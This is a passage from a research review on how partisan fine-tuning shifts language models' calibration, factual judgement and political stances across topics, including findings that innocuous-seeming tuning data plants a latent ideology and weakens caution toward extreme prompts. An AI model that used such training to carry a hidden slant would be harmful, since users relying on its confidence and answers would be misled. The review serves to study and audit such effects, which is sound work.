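$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|acc_m - conf_m\right|$$

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* in each answer and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

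$$Brier = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better for both measures. ECE overstates miscalibration on short tests because it takes absolute values, so chance errors in the bins add up instead of cancelling. With 400 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would score around 0.05.

A low ECE also doesn't show that a model's confidence is informative. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that when GPT-5-mini judged how formal a text was, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.316. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its past accuracy, cut this to between 0.042 and 0.060, depending on the method. But the Brier score fell from 0.353 to about 0.25, which is what a model would get by reporting 50% confidence every time. The adjusted confidence was well calibrated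 but almost useless for deciding which answers to trust.

Measured calibration also depends heavily on how the researcher obtains the model's confidence. On the same task, Qwen2.5-7B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.076 when its confidence was taken from the probabilities of the words in its answer, and 0.394 when it was taken from a confidence level the model wrote out. A comparison of a model before and after tuning therefore has to use the same method both times, and preferably should be repeated with at least one other method.

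Cacioli argues that ECE can rank models differently from discernment. The chat version of Llama had a lower ECE than Mistral (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral had higher discernment on a version of *d′* that allows for unequal spreads (1.97 against 1.39). The argument is sound, but this example is weak. Grouping the answers differently lowered Mistral's discernment figure to between 1.45 and 1.59, and Llama scored higher on a third measure, the chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one (0.773 against 0.713).

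### An invented example

Imagine a test with 100 claims of each type. These invented figures show how many a starting model and a right-tuned version of it accept:

| Claims | Starting model | Right-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| True, suits the right | 80 | 90 |
| False, suits the right | 20 | 30 |
| True, suits the left | 80 | 70 |
| False, suits the left | 20 | 10 |

The starting model reports 80% confidence in every verdict. The tuned model reports 95% when it accepts a claim that suits the right or rejects one that suits the left, and 80% otherwise.

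| Measure | Starting model | Right-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| *d′*, claims that suit the right | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| *d′*, claims that suit the left | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| *c*, claims that suit the right | 0 | −0.38 |
| *c*, claims that suit the left | 0 | +0.38 |
| Average confidence | 80% | 89% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.183 |

Both models get 320 of the 400 claims right. Splitting accuracy by camp doesn't reveal a difference either, because the tuned model judges 160 of each camp's 200 claims correctly. The harm is that the tuned model's errors lean to the right, with 60 of its 80 favouring that camp, compared with 40 of the starting model's 80. The criterion detects this lean, with a gap of 0.76 between the camps and a standard error of about 0.15. The small rise in *d′* is well within chance, since its standard error is about 0.2.

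The tuned model's confidence is now misleading too. Of its 240 verdicts that favor the right, 75% are correct, but its reported confidence in them is 95%. Of the other 160, 87.5% are correct, and its reported confidence is 80%. A user who relied on reported confidence would therefore put more trust in the less accurate verdicts.

ECE detects the problem here only because the model's confidence changed with the direction of its verdicts. If the tuned model had kept reporting 80% confidence in every verdict, all its verdicts would have landed in one bin, 80% of them would have been correct, and its ECE would have been zero. It would still have been overconfident when it agreed with the right and underconfident when it didn't. So a researcher should report confidence minus accuracy, with its sign, separately for verdicts that suit the camp and verdicts that don't.

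### Personas and party labels

Real models can behave somewhat like the invented one, at least when prompted to play a role. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), models prompted with political personas judged whether content was harmful. The personas hardly changed overall accuracy, but they changed the kinds of errors the models made. Personas from the top right of the political map usually had the highest precision, meaning that most of what they flagged really was harmful, but they missed a lot of harmful content. Those from the bottom left caught more of it and raised more false alarms. This looks like a shift in *c* that overall accuracy did not reflect. However, whether a post is harmful is partly a value judgement, so the same personas might not have this effect on judgements of checkable facts.

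Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested how models judge factual statements in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*. They gave models 3,547 statements by Republicans and Democrats, 1,615 of them true, and asked the models to label each one 1 (true) or 0 (false). Some prompts also named the speaker's party. The experiment didn't change any weights or ask the models to take a side.

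With the party label, GPT-4's accuracy rose slightly, from 67.7% to 69.6%, while its rate of false positives (false statements that it marked as true) nearly doubled, from 0.059 to 0.112. The appendix doesn't specify whether this rate is among all statements or only the false ones, but the result is similar either way. Excluding the few statements that GPT-4 didn't answer, *d′* is 1.03 without the label and 1.02 with it on one reading, and 1.21 and 1.13 on the other. The criterion falls by 0.3 to 0.4 on both. The label seems to have made GPT-4 more likely to call statements true, with little effect on its ability to distinguish true statements from false ones.

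That bias was similar for both parties, though. False positives rose from 0.063 to 0.119 for Democrats and from 0.057 to 0.107 for Republicans. A single value of *c* for the whole test would have shown a large shift, but not that it applied to both parties.

Jeoung and colleagues draw more attention to Llama2-70B, which was right on 73.9% of the Democrats' statements and 57.1% of the Republicans' when given the party label. But the label cut the share of statements the model answered from 72.6% to 3.8%. The accuracy comparison therefore uses only about 23 statements by Democrats and 112 by Republicans. The difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, which makes it much less clear than the drop in answers.

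Some models treat political parties differently even without a persona or partisan tuning. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) examined how a GPT model responded to misinformation about German parties. The model rejected false claims about the far-right AfD more strongly than those about other parties, even on subjects it knew little about. This looks more like response bias than discernment, because rejections based on knowledge should have become rarer where the model knew less.

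Motivated reasoning means processing information so as to reach a conclusion one wants. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four experiments on political opinion with ten models to test whether models without a persona do something similar. In one experiment, the instructions warn participants that they will have to justify their party affiliation, which makes people agree with their party more. Of the 22 correlations between the models' average responses and people's, only three were significant, and none was strong.

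This isn't very surprising, because a model without a persona has no party affiliation. Pate and colleagues cite work by Dash and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues in which assigned personas did bias models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. A tuned model might be more like a model with a persona, but none of these experiments changed weights. The four that Pate and colleagues repeated also measured opinions and ratings of arguments, not factual accuracy.

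### Invented claims in answers about the news

One-sided error can also appear in what a model makes up. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) tested four unmodified models on questions about 21,727 American news articles, which they had to answer using only the article as evidence. One program flagged the sentences that the article didn't support, and another classified those sentences as left- or right-leaning. Unsupported sentences accounted for between 7.8% (GPT-4o-mini) and 21.3% (DeepSeek 7B) of the models' answers.

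The classifier labelled 67.5% of the unsupported sentences left-leaning, and 63.2% even when the article came from a right-leaning source. Wang and colleagues conclude that models add left-leaning content when they depart from the article.

The direction of the result depends on the classifier, which had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of only 0.74. Random errors would make the lean look smaller than it is, as the paper argues, but a classifier trained on whole articles could also tend to label short, bland sentences as left-leaning. The published figures imply that about 70% of the unsupported sentences from left-leaning sources got the left-leaning label, so the source made a difference of only about 7 points. A lean in the models and a lean in the classifier would explain this equally well. Running the classifier on the supported sentences would help distinguish the two explanations.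 If it also labelled two-thirds of those as left-leaning, the lean would be weak evidence about what the models invent.

The findings on uncertainty don't have this problem. For the three open models, Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of each word choice, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible words. Entropy averaged 0.639 for unsupported sentences and 0.323 for supported ones. They estimate that a difference of that size roughly triples the odds that a sentence is unsupported. The models' internal probabilities therefore gave some indication that a sentence was unsupported, even if its wording sounded sure. Among the unsupported sentences, higher entropy was also associated with a left-leaning label in DeepSeek and Llama, but not in Mistral.

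The method would suit partisan tuning well because any fixed lean in the classifier would affect both models in a mirror pair. A difference between the two models would therefore be much easier to interpret than either model's score alone.

### Is preference training still to blame?

The familiar claim that preference training harms calibration comes from GPT-4, a 2023 model. More recent evidence is mixed, and some of it points to a different stage of training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the discernment (*d′*) of answers from six open base models with that of versions that had gone through later training. Later training lowered *d′* by 0.34 on average when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. But it corrected answers that several base models had got badly wrong when judging whether statements containing a negation were true.

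The developers of two of the models had published copies from each stage of training. In both, the change in judging authorship arose during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. Laubrock didn't measure ECE, so this result doesn't overturn the finding about GPT-4. But it means a partisan model tuned only on written answers, without DPO, could still lose discernment.

Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. The probes could generally separate human from AI texts and true from false statements even where the models' answers couldn't, so the models had information that their answers didn't use properly. In another experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. In partisan tuning, accurate examples on one subject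 could similarly disturb a model's judgement on another.

### Testing calibration in a partisan model

A brief search found no direct measurement of calibration in a partisan-tuned model. Paschalides and colleagues scored their models on political tasks. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* lists an evaluation called "in-domain calibration", but the name alone doesn't show whether it compares confidence with accuracy.

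The missing experiment would compare a mirror pair with the starting model and neutral controls, using several training runs of each. The models should have open weights, because some commercial services provide too little information about a model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues could see only the five most likely options for each word GPT-4o-mini chose, and the difference in entropy between its supported and unsupported sentences almost disappeared.

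A researcher could start with the 24,611 claims that DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected from the fact-checking site PolitiFact for *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. The claims date from 2007 to 2024 and come with their verdicts and speakers. People from both camps should check the verdicts and decide which side each claim helps, since a Republican's statement doesn't always help the right.

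Suppose a model accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If tuning raised both rates by about 3 points for congenial claims and lowered them by about 3 points for uncongenial ones, *c* would differ by 0.2 between the two groups. To detect this difference reliably without pairing the answers by question, a researcher would need about 800 claims of each of the four types (true or false, congenial or uncongenial), or 3,200 in all.

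Each model would give a verdict on each claim and the probability that the claim is true. The researcher would also record the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "true" and "false". DeVerna and colleagues let models answer "Not Enough Information". A test of partisan models should too, because a model that stops using this option has changed even if its verdicts are as accurate as before. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, must be the same for every model. Cacioli found that raising it made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones while accuracy fell.

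If partisan content distorts judgement, *c* should shift in opposite directions in the two partisan models, and each should be overconfident in verdicts that favour its own camp. The neutral controls should show neither pattern. If every tuned model, including the controls, is equally overconfident about everything, the tuning process is the more likely cause. Probes trained on the starting model and on each tuned model could then show whether a model still contains information about which claims are true when it gives the wrong verdict.

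## Measuring whether a stance on one issue spreads to others

A model trained to oppose gun control may also come to oppose abortion or a carbon tax, and it could then make factual errors on those subjects too. A test that covers only facts about guns would miss those errors, so it makes sense to measure how far the stance has spread before choosing which facts to check.

### How to score spillover

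The basic test is to tune a model on one issue, ask it and the starting model the same questions about other issues, and compare the sides they take. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, ran the first systematic version. In their experiment, a judge model labels each answer left, neutral or right, and a model's score on a topic is

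$$S = \text{share of right-leaning answers} - \text{share of left-leaning answers}$$

The score runs from −1 (every answer leans left) to +1 (every answer leans right). Spillover from topic *t* to topic *u* is the change in the score on *u* after tuning on *t*:

$$\Delta_{t \to u} = S_u(\text{tuned on } t) - S_u(\text{starting model})$$

Suppose a model gives 60% left-leaning and 20% right-leaning answers about abortion, for a score of −0.4 (the right-leaning share minus the left-leaning share). After training on right-leaning answers about guns, it gives 40% of each on abortion and scores 0. The spillover is +0.4, although the model now favours neither side on abortion.

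The partisan content may not have caused all of that, since Kamal and colleagues found that neutral data can move a model's politics as well. A mirror pair helps to separate the two effects. If the right-tuned model shifts by Δ_R and the left-tuned one by Δ_L, then

$$\text{common part} = \frac{\Delta_R + \Delta_L}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{partisan part} = \frac{\Delta_R - \Delta_L}{2}$$

If the left-tuned twin in the example moved by −0.1, the common part is +0.15 and the partisan part is 0.25. This split assumes that the two sets of answers push the model equally hard, so it doesn't replace a neutral control.

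The change common to all training targets can be large. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed three models towards each of 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking, and scored the results on all 24. None of the traits was a party allegiance. The untargeted traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one. Some of this change was similar whichever trait was targeted, which the paper calls drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift moved the model back towards its base version, from before it was trained as a chatbot. If a chatbot leans further left than its base model, almost any tuning might therefore move it right, even tuning on an unrelated subject such as cooking.

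Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measure changes in untargeted values relative to the gain on the targeted one. This makes weak and strong tuning easier to compare. If the targeted issue is guns, a shift of 0.2 on abortion is large when the stance on guns moved by 0.3, but small when it moved by 1.5. The ratio can mislead, however, when a model starts out closer to one end of the scale on some topics than on others, as the first experiment shows.

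### Six topics and two older models

Chen and colleagues built IDEOINST, a dataset of about 6,000 questions on six topics. They started with survey questions from the Pew Research Center, had GPT-4 write similar ones until each topic had at least 1,000, and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4 then answered every question twice, once from a left-wing perspective and once from a right-wing one, in under 100 words and without naming the side.

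In each run, the researchers tuned Llama-2-7B or GPT-3.5 on roughly 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from one topic and one political side. Before each run, they used GPT-3.5 to remove any training questions that touched on the other five topics. Otherwise, a question about guns, such as whether migrants should be allowed to own firearms, would teach the model something about immigration directly.

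These are the shifts in Llama-2-7B after right-leaning training, calculated from the published shares of left and right answers. Positive numbers are shifts to the right.

| Tuned on | Crime and guns | Economy | Gender | Immigration | Race | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | +0.92 | +0.93 | +0.44 | 0.00 | +0.81 | +0.01 |
| Economy | +0.54 | +1.54 | +0.87 | +0.22 | +1.22 | +0.27 |
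| Gender | +0.23 | +1.25 | +1.12 | +0.24 | +1.16 | +0.09 |
| Immigration | −0.20 | +0.48 | +0.70 | +0.90 | +0.64 | −0.06 |
| Race | +0.45 | +1.34 | +0.90 | +0.11 | +1.34 | +0.16 |
| Science | +0.46 | +1.15 | +0.79 | +0.14 | +0.99 | +0.34 |

The shifts depend more on the topic tested than on the topic used in training. Scores on economy, gender and race moved a long way whatever the training topic, while scores on immigration and science hardly moved unless the training was about them. The model's starting scores explain much of this. They were between −0.66 and −0.83 on economy, gender and race, and within 0.06 of zero on the other three topics. The large shifts therefore partly reflect the loss of a left lean rather than the gain of a right-wing stance. After right-leaning training on immigration, Llama-2 took a right-wing stance on that topic but scored between −0.25 and −0.06 on the other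 five, slightly left of neutral.

After right-leaning training on crime and guns, GPT-3.5 also became right-wing on the other five topics, where its scores rose from between −0.85 and −0.29 to between +0.34 and +0.80. Its average shift on those topics was 1.25, compared with 1.03 on guns, but it started near the centre on guns, at −0.11, and couldn't have moved right by more than 1.11. The ratio of untargeted to targeted change can therefore make it look as if the training affected the other topics more than guns. Reporting where a model ends up, as well as how far it moved, avoids this confusion.

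In the table, training Llama-2 to the right on immigration unexpectedly moved it 0.20 to the left on guns, while training it to the left moved it 0.51 to the left. The common part of these shifts is their average, −0.35, and the partisan part is half their difference, +0.16. The right-leaning answers therefore probably pushed the model to the right on guns, but something else pushed it harder to the left.

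The right-leaning data were also less consistently slanted than the left-leaning data on some topics. GPT-4 labelled 88% of the right-leaning answers on guns as right-leaning, but only 43% on gender and 35% on science, and it labelled most of the rest as neutral. It labelled 98% of the left-leaning answers on guns as left-leaning, 98% on gender and 71% on science.

### A prompt that asks for an ideology

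Before every test question, Chen and colleagues told the models to answer in a way that "reflects a distinct political ideology", whether right, left or neutral. The starting models got the same instruction, so the comparison is fair, but the test measures which side a model takes when told to pick one. Spillover might be much smaller when a user asks an ordinary question.

GPT-4 wrote the training answers and also judged the results, so a tuned model might have scored as partisan just for picking up GPT-4's idea of partisan phrasing. Three human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels reasonably well (a kappa of 0.70 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Chen and colleagues also gave the tuned models the Political Compass statements and had a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet, label the answers. GPT-3.5 still moved between 0.63 and 0.89 to the right after right-leaning training.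 Llama-2 moved between 0.52 and 0.71 to the left after left-leaning training, but only 0.03 to 0.34 to the right after right-leaning training. The spillover in GPT-3.5 therefore looks robust, but the rightward spillover in Llama-2 looks much smaller than it does in the table.

A small amount of training data can shift a model's stance on other issues. A hundred left-leaning answers about gender moved Llama-2's score on immigration from about zero to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning ones hardly changed that score, but they moved the model well to the right on the economy and race.

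Mixing in other data didn't prevent the spread either. Chen and colleagues combined 1,000 partisan answers on gender with all 52,000 examples in Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset, and the model's stance on other topics still shifted substantially. But Alpaca moved the model to the left on its own, so it was a poor choice of neutral data. *Value Drifts* (2025) may explain why. It reports that models trained on Alpaca became more inclined to express support, while those trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, moved quickly towards neutral answers. If a test proposes more left-wing policies than right-wing ones, a model that becomes more likely to agree will appear to have moved left.

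### Sports teams and Trump's tweets

All the training data in IDEOINST are openly political. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) used data with only a faint political association. He trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to answer when asked for their favourite sports team. One was trained on 99 examples to name teams from the American South, and the other on 98 examples to name teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

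He then asked nine questions fixed in advance, such as how much the model supports gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9, and recorded the probability of each possible answer. The starting model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. In both tuned models the probability was spread over more numbers, and for some questions the centre moved by several points. For example, both often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the starting model rated it at 5.

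But the two models changed in much the same way. Both became more favourable to the Second Amendment, which protects gun ownership, and to abortion. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, its shift toward gun rights would have seemed to confirm the prediction. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites his paper as showing that sports preferences shift political beliefs. That is accurate but incomplete, because the shift had no partisan direction.

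Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, since the starting model usually denies having any. They also became less coherent. When he asked the coastal model why it had rated its support for abortion at 9, one of its replies was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The training data may have caused this, because it paired a single question with almost a hundred different answers, and a model fits such data best by spreading probability widely.

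The style of the training text may matter more than such faint associations. In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. It then labelled nearly all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on the rewritten excerpts gave significantly more authoritarian answers to the Political Compass Test. Fine-tuning on an equal mix of rewritten and original excerpts had a smaller effect.

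The experiment had a good control, a copy of GPT-4.1 tuned on the original excerpts, which have the same content without the style. But Trump's way of writing is itself a very strong political signal, so the result doesn't show that bluntness or exclamation marks in general make a model authoritarian. The researcher also trained only one model on each dataset.

### Two hundred questions about economics

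*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, is probably the fullest study of spillover so far. Its training data consist of 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers, written in polite, dry academic prose. For example, the right-leaning answer on the best tax base recommends taxing consumption because this avoids taxing savings twice, while the left-leaning answer recommends taxing capital income and wealth because the rich own most of both. The researchers used keyword searches and their own reading to confirm that the answers stayed on the subject, then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

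They define two properties of spillover. *Breadth* is the range of categories in which the tuned model's stance differs significantly from the starting model's. To measure it, they used about 500 prompts in hand-picked categories, from criminal justice and pre-1900 history to food and holidays. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing), so a negative shift is a move to the right, the opposite of the sign convention for IDEOINST. *Amplification* is how much more the model's stance shifts after tuning than when it is prompted with some of the same examples.

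The mean shift was −0.19 for the right-tuned model and +0.17 for the left-tuned one. Both shifted significantly in all ten main categories, including health, education and cultural taste. Their answers to 46 questions about hobbies and practical skills (such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious) barely changed. When asked to turn left or right, the starting model chose right 45% of the time, the right-tuned model 49% and the left-tuned model 36%. Which way to turn is not a political question, so some of the measured spillover may come from shallow associations between words.

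Data that a company might actually use had nearly as much effect. Tuning on 62 questions about practical finance, such as pricing and portfolio allocation, shifted the model by −0.14 or +0.13, depending on the slant of the answers. Tuning on 50 questions about workplace policy shifted it by +0.15, about 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics answers. The paper calls the slant in these datasets incidental. That is fair for the finance questions, but the workplace answers contain positions on pronouns, pay gaps and returning to the office that most readers would recognise as left-leaning.

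### The balanced control also moved right

The balanced model also moved right, by a small but significant amount in all ten main categories, which complicates the near symmetry of the two headline figures. The table compares the three economics models on four measures, two of them from a replication with Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. Each figure is a shift from the starting model, and negative numbers are moves to the right. The measures use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

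| Measure | Right-tuned | Balanced | Left-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, judge's scores, average of ten categories | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4.1, OpinionsQA | −0.039 | −0.013 | +0.025 |
| Gemma-3, judge's scores | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3, choice between two answers | −0.18 | −0.07 | +0.07 |

Relative to the balanced model, the right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 by about 0.15 in the first row and the left-leaning answers moved it by about 0.25, so the left-leaning data may have had the stronger effect. On Gemma-3, the balanced model was further right than the right-tuned one by the judge's scores, so those scores give no evidence that right-leaning answers moved the model further right than balanced answers did. The forced choice between two answers does show a rightward effect of about 0.11.

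Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics still has right-wing implications for GPT-4.1. Alternatively, training on even-handed answers may have removed some of the starting model's left lean. On economics questions not in the tuning data, GPT-4.1 started at 0.54 and the balanced model scored 0.50, exactly in the middle. Gemma-3 similarly went from 0.58 to 0.52 on the main questions. But when Gemma-3 had to choose between two answers, it picked the left-wing one 39% of the time before balanced tuning and 32% after. This moved it further from the middle, so a return to neutrality can't be the whole explanation.

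OpinionsQA, in the second row, needs no judge. It consists of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, and it scores how closely the model's spread of answers matches that of a group of real people. The figure in the table is the match with Democrats minus the match with Republicans. This gap was 0.047 for the starting model, and tuning to the right cut it to 0.008. The change came entirely from a closer match with Republicans, which rose from 0.662 to 0.703, while the match with Democrats stayed at about 0.71. The right-tuned model lost its lean on ordinary survey questions without becoming recognisably Republican, which is a much milder change than the judge's scores indicate.

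Adding unrelated training data reduced the spread more in the right-tuned model than in the left-tuned one. Graham and colleagues retrained both models with 200 generic examples, mostly programming and how-to questions, added to the 200 economics ones. The right-tuned model's mean shift shrank to −0.02 and was significant in only two of the ten categories. The left-tuned model's shrank by about half, to +0.10, and remained significant in all ten. They attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's original leftward lean, which reinforces the left-tuning but counteracts the right-tuning.

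Chen and colleagues found a substantial effect even with 50 neutral examples for every partisan one, while an equal mix nearly cancelled the shift to the right in Graham and colleagues' study. But Chen and colleagues used 1,000 partisan examples, five times as many as Graham and colleagues, so the number of partisan examples might matter more than their share. Varying the two separately would test this.

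### What five examples in a prompt can do

To measure amplification, Graham and colleagues gave the starting model five of a tuned model's training examples in its instructions and told it to keep the same perspective "across all topics — not just economics". They repeated this with five random draws. These are the average shifts, from a separate set of runs:

| Model | New economics questions | Ten other categories |
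|---|---|---|
| Tuned on right-leaning answers | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Prompted with five right-leaning examples | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| Tuned on left-leaning answers | +0.26 | +0.20 |
| Prompted with five left-leaning examples | +0.22 | +0.15 |

On economics, five examples in a prompt shifted the model almost as much as tuning did. On other subjects, the left-leaning examples had about three-quarters of the effect of tuning, and the right-leaning ones had almost none. Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a way to predict the direction in which tuning will move a model, because it takes little compute. Their results support this only for the left. On criminal justice, the topic that changed most, prompting with right-leaning examples moved the model 0.11 to the left, whereas tuning moved it 0.31 to the right.

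The tuned models also saw 200 examples while the prompted ones saw five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. At about 150 words each, the 200 examples total some 30,000 words and would fit easily in a GPT-4.1 prompt. If a prompt with all 200 caused as much spillover as tuning did, the extra spillover would come from the number of examples. If it didn't, changing the weights would be the more likely cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* points to neurons that govern stance on several topics at once, while Graham and colleagues suspect that the model infers a persona.

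### Extreme answers and lost caution

Some of the tuned models also gave extreme answers. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left ones, and many of these push the model towards an extreme position. The right-tuned model endorsed claims about innate differences between racial groups, and the left-tuned model argued that real social change requires violence or the threat of it. A judge scored how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1:

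| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-tuned | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-tuned | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The right-tuned model's score on the hard-left prompts nearly tripled after tuning. If tuning had only moved the model to the right, it should have resisted those prompts at least as well as before. The balanced model, which wasn't tuned toward either side, scored as high as the right-tuned model on the hard-right prompts. Part of the change therefore looks like lost caution rather than a new ideology. The training answers were all confident and direct, and learning to answer that way may make a model easier to lead in any direction. Wachter and colleagues similarly found that partisan tuning nearly eliminated refusals.

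The tie between the right-tuned and balanced models may have been due to chance. When Graham and colleagues reran the hard-right prompts, the right-tuned model scored 0.40, the balanced model 0.29 and the starting model 0.14. The scale ran in the opposite direction in this run, so these scores are reversed to match the earlier ones.

Their open questions separate the two explanations better. These eight prompts ask what the model thinks about a group or a topic, such as immigrants, without suggesting an answer. Over 20 attempts at each prompt, the right-tuned model gave an extreme answer 28% of the time and the left-tuned model 1% of the time. The starting and balanced models never did. Training on right-leaning economics answers evidently changed the model in a way that training on balanced ones didn't. The 28% is a rough figure because there were only eight questions (the 95% interval runs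 from 7% to 48%), and none of the extreme answers concerned gay marriage or women in leadership.

The loss of caution also seems to be limited to politics. On 40 prompts in which users describe delusions or dangerous health plans, the right-tuned and left-tuned models both pushed back slightly more than the starting model (0.82 compared with 0.74).

In an audit, it's best to report results for leading and open prompts separately. A high score only on leading prompts suggests that the model has become more easily swayed by the wording of a prompt, in which case the neutral control should have a similar score. Extreme answers to open prompts are better evidence that the tuning instilled a view.

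### Mathematics scores and unchecked facts

The spillover did not visibly hurt the models' mathematics, since all three economics models scored about as well on GSM8K as the starting model. The large drop after training on false claims about food safety seems to come from the falsehoods rather than the style. A model that Graham and colleagues tuned on accurate food-safety advice in the tone of a wellness magazine scored 94.5%, compared with 94.6% for the starting model.

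But arithmetic problems can't show whether the economics models became less truthful on the subjects their stances spread to. For instance, the right-tuned model's answer about immigrants included the claim that the fiscal effect of immigration stays negative for several decades. This is an empirical claim whose truth depends heavily on which immigrants, which country and which costs one counts. Graham and colleagues scored such answers for slant and extremity, but not for accuracy.

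The missing step is a fairly simple test of the model on a balanced set of true and false claims in each category where its stance moved. If a model trained only on economics started accepting false claims about crime, the damage to its truthfulness would have spread along with its stance. If it took new positions on crime but judged claims about crime as well as before, the spillover would affect only its neutrality.

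### How much spillover to expect from people

A person who wants lower taxes is more likely than average to oppose gun control, so a model that links the two isn't necessarily distorting anything. Surveys provide a rough baseline for how strong that link is among people. If people's views on taxes and guns correlate at 0.3, those who are two standard deviations to the right of average on taxes will average 0.6 standard deviations to the right on guns. If tuning a model on taxes moved it by two standard deviations on taxes and 1.5 on guns, the link would be two and a half times as strong as in the population.

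Even without partisan tuning, language models exaggerate the links between people's stances on different issues when they role-play as those people. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three recent models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had them answer the same questions. Correlations between answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong in the simulated responses as in the real ones. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the only leading commercial model in the test, so the problem does not seem to be shrinking as models improve. The study used role prompts rather than tuning, but it suggests that models already contain many associations between issues that partisan tuning could draw on.

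Survey correlations are too lenient a standard for the model in one respect, because they show how opinions go together across different people, not what happens when one person changes their mind. Somebody who reads 200 persuasive pages on tax policy may well come to favour lower taxes, but will probably keep the same view of guns. The standard can also be too strict. Political scientists have long found that people who follow politics closely have more consistent views than the rest of the public, as Bang and colleagues note. A model meant to write like a party activist should therefore link issues more tightly than the average voter does, and its developers would do better to compare it with activists.

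## Why stances spread and how to confine them

Researchers have two main explanations for why tuning a model on one political issue moves its stance on others. The first is that a model may use the same internal parts for guns, abortion and taxes, so training that changes those parts for one issue changes them for all. The second is that a model may learn a latent persona from its tuning data, so that on other subjects it also imitates the kind of person who would write such answers.

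The explanations suggest different remedies. A developer could protect the shared parts during training or change what the training data imply about the speaker.

### The search for political neurons

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues looked for mechanisms shared across political topics in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model is a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer has attention heads, which gather information from earlier words, and a feed-forward network with thousands of units called neurons. For every word or word fragment in a text, each neuron produces a number called its activation.

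The researchers tuned a mirror pair on each of the six topics in IDEOINST, the dataset that Chen and colleagues built. Both models in a pair then processed the same questions and answers. The score of neuron *i* on topic *t* measures how far its activations differed between the two models:

$$D_i(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}[j] - a_i^{\text{left}}[j]\right)^2}$$

Here *a*[*j*] is the neuron's activation at position *j* in the answers, and *N* is the number of positions. If a neuron's activations at three positions are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the right-tuned model and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 in the left-tuned one, its score is about 0.52.

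For each of the six topics, Zhang and colleagues kept the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They call the neurons that appeared on all six lists, about 4.35% of all neurons, *general political neurons*. They call the rest of each list, about 0.65% of all neurons, *topic-specific*.

The two figures add up to 5% because that was the cut-off, so they don't show that 5% of a model is devoted to politics. The overlap is more interesting, because about 87% of each list was the same for all six topics, whereas six unrelated lists would share almost nothing. However, some neurons may be on every list because they react strongly to any training. Running the same procedure on two models tuned to write recipes in opposite styles would show how many of the general neurons have anything to do with politics. The label "topic-specific" is also loose, since a neuron on five of the six lists counts as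 specific to each of the five.

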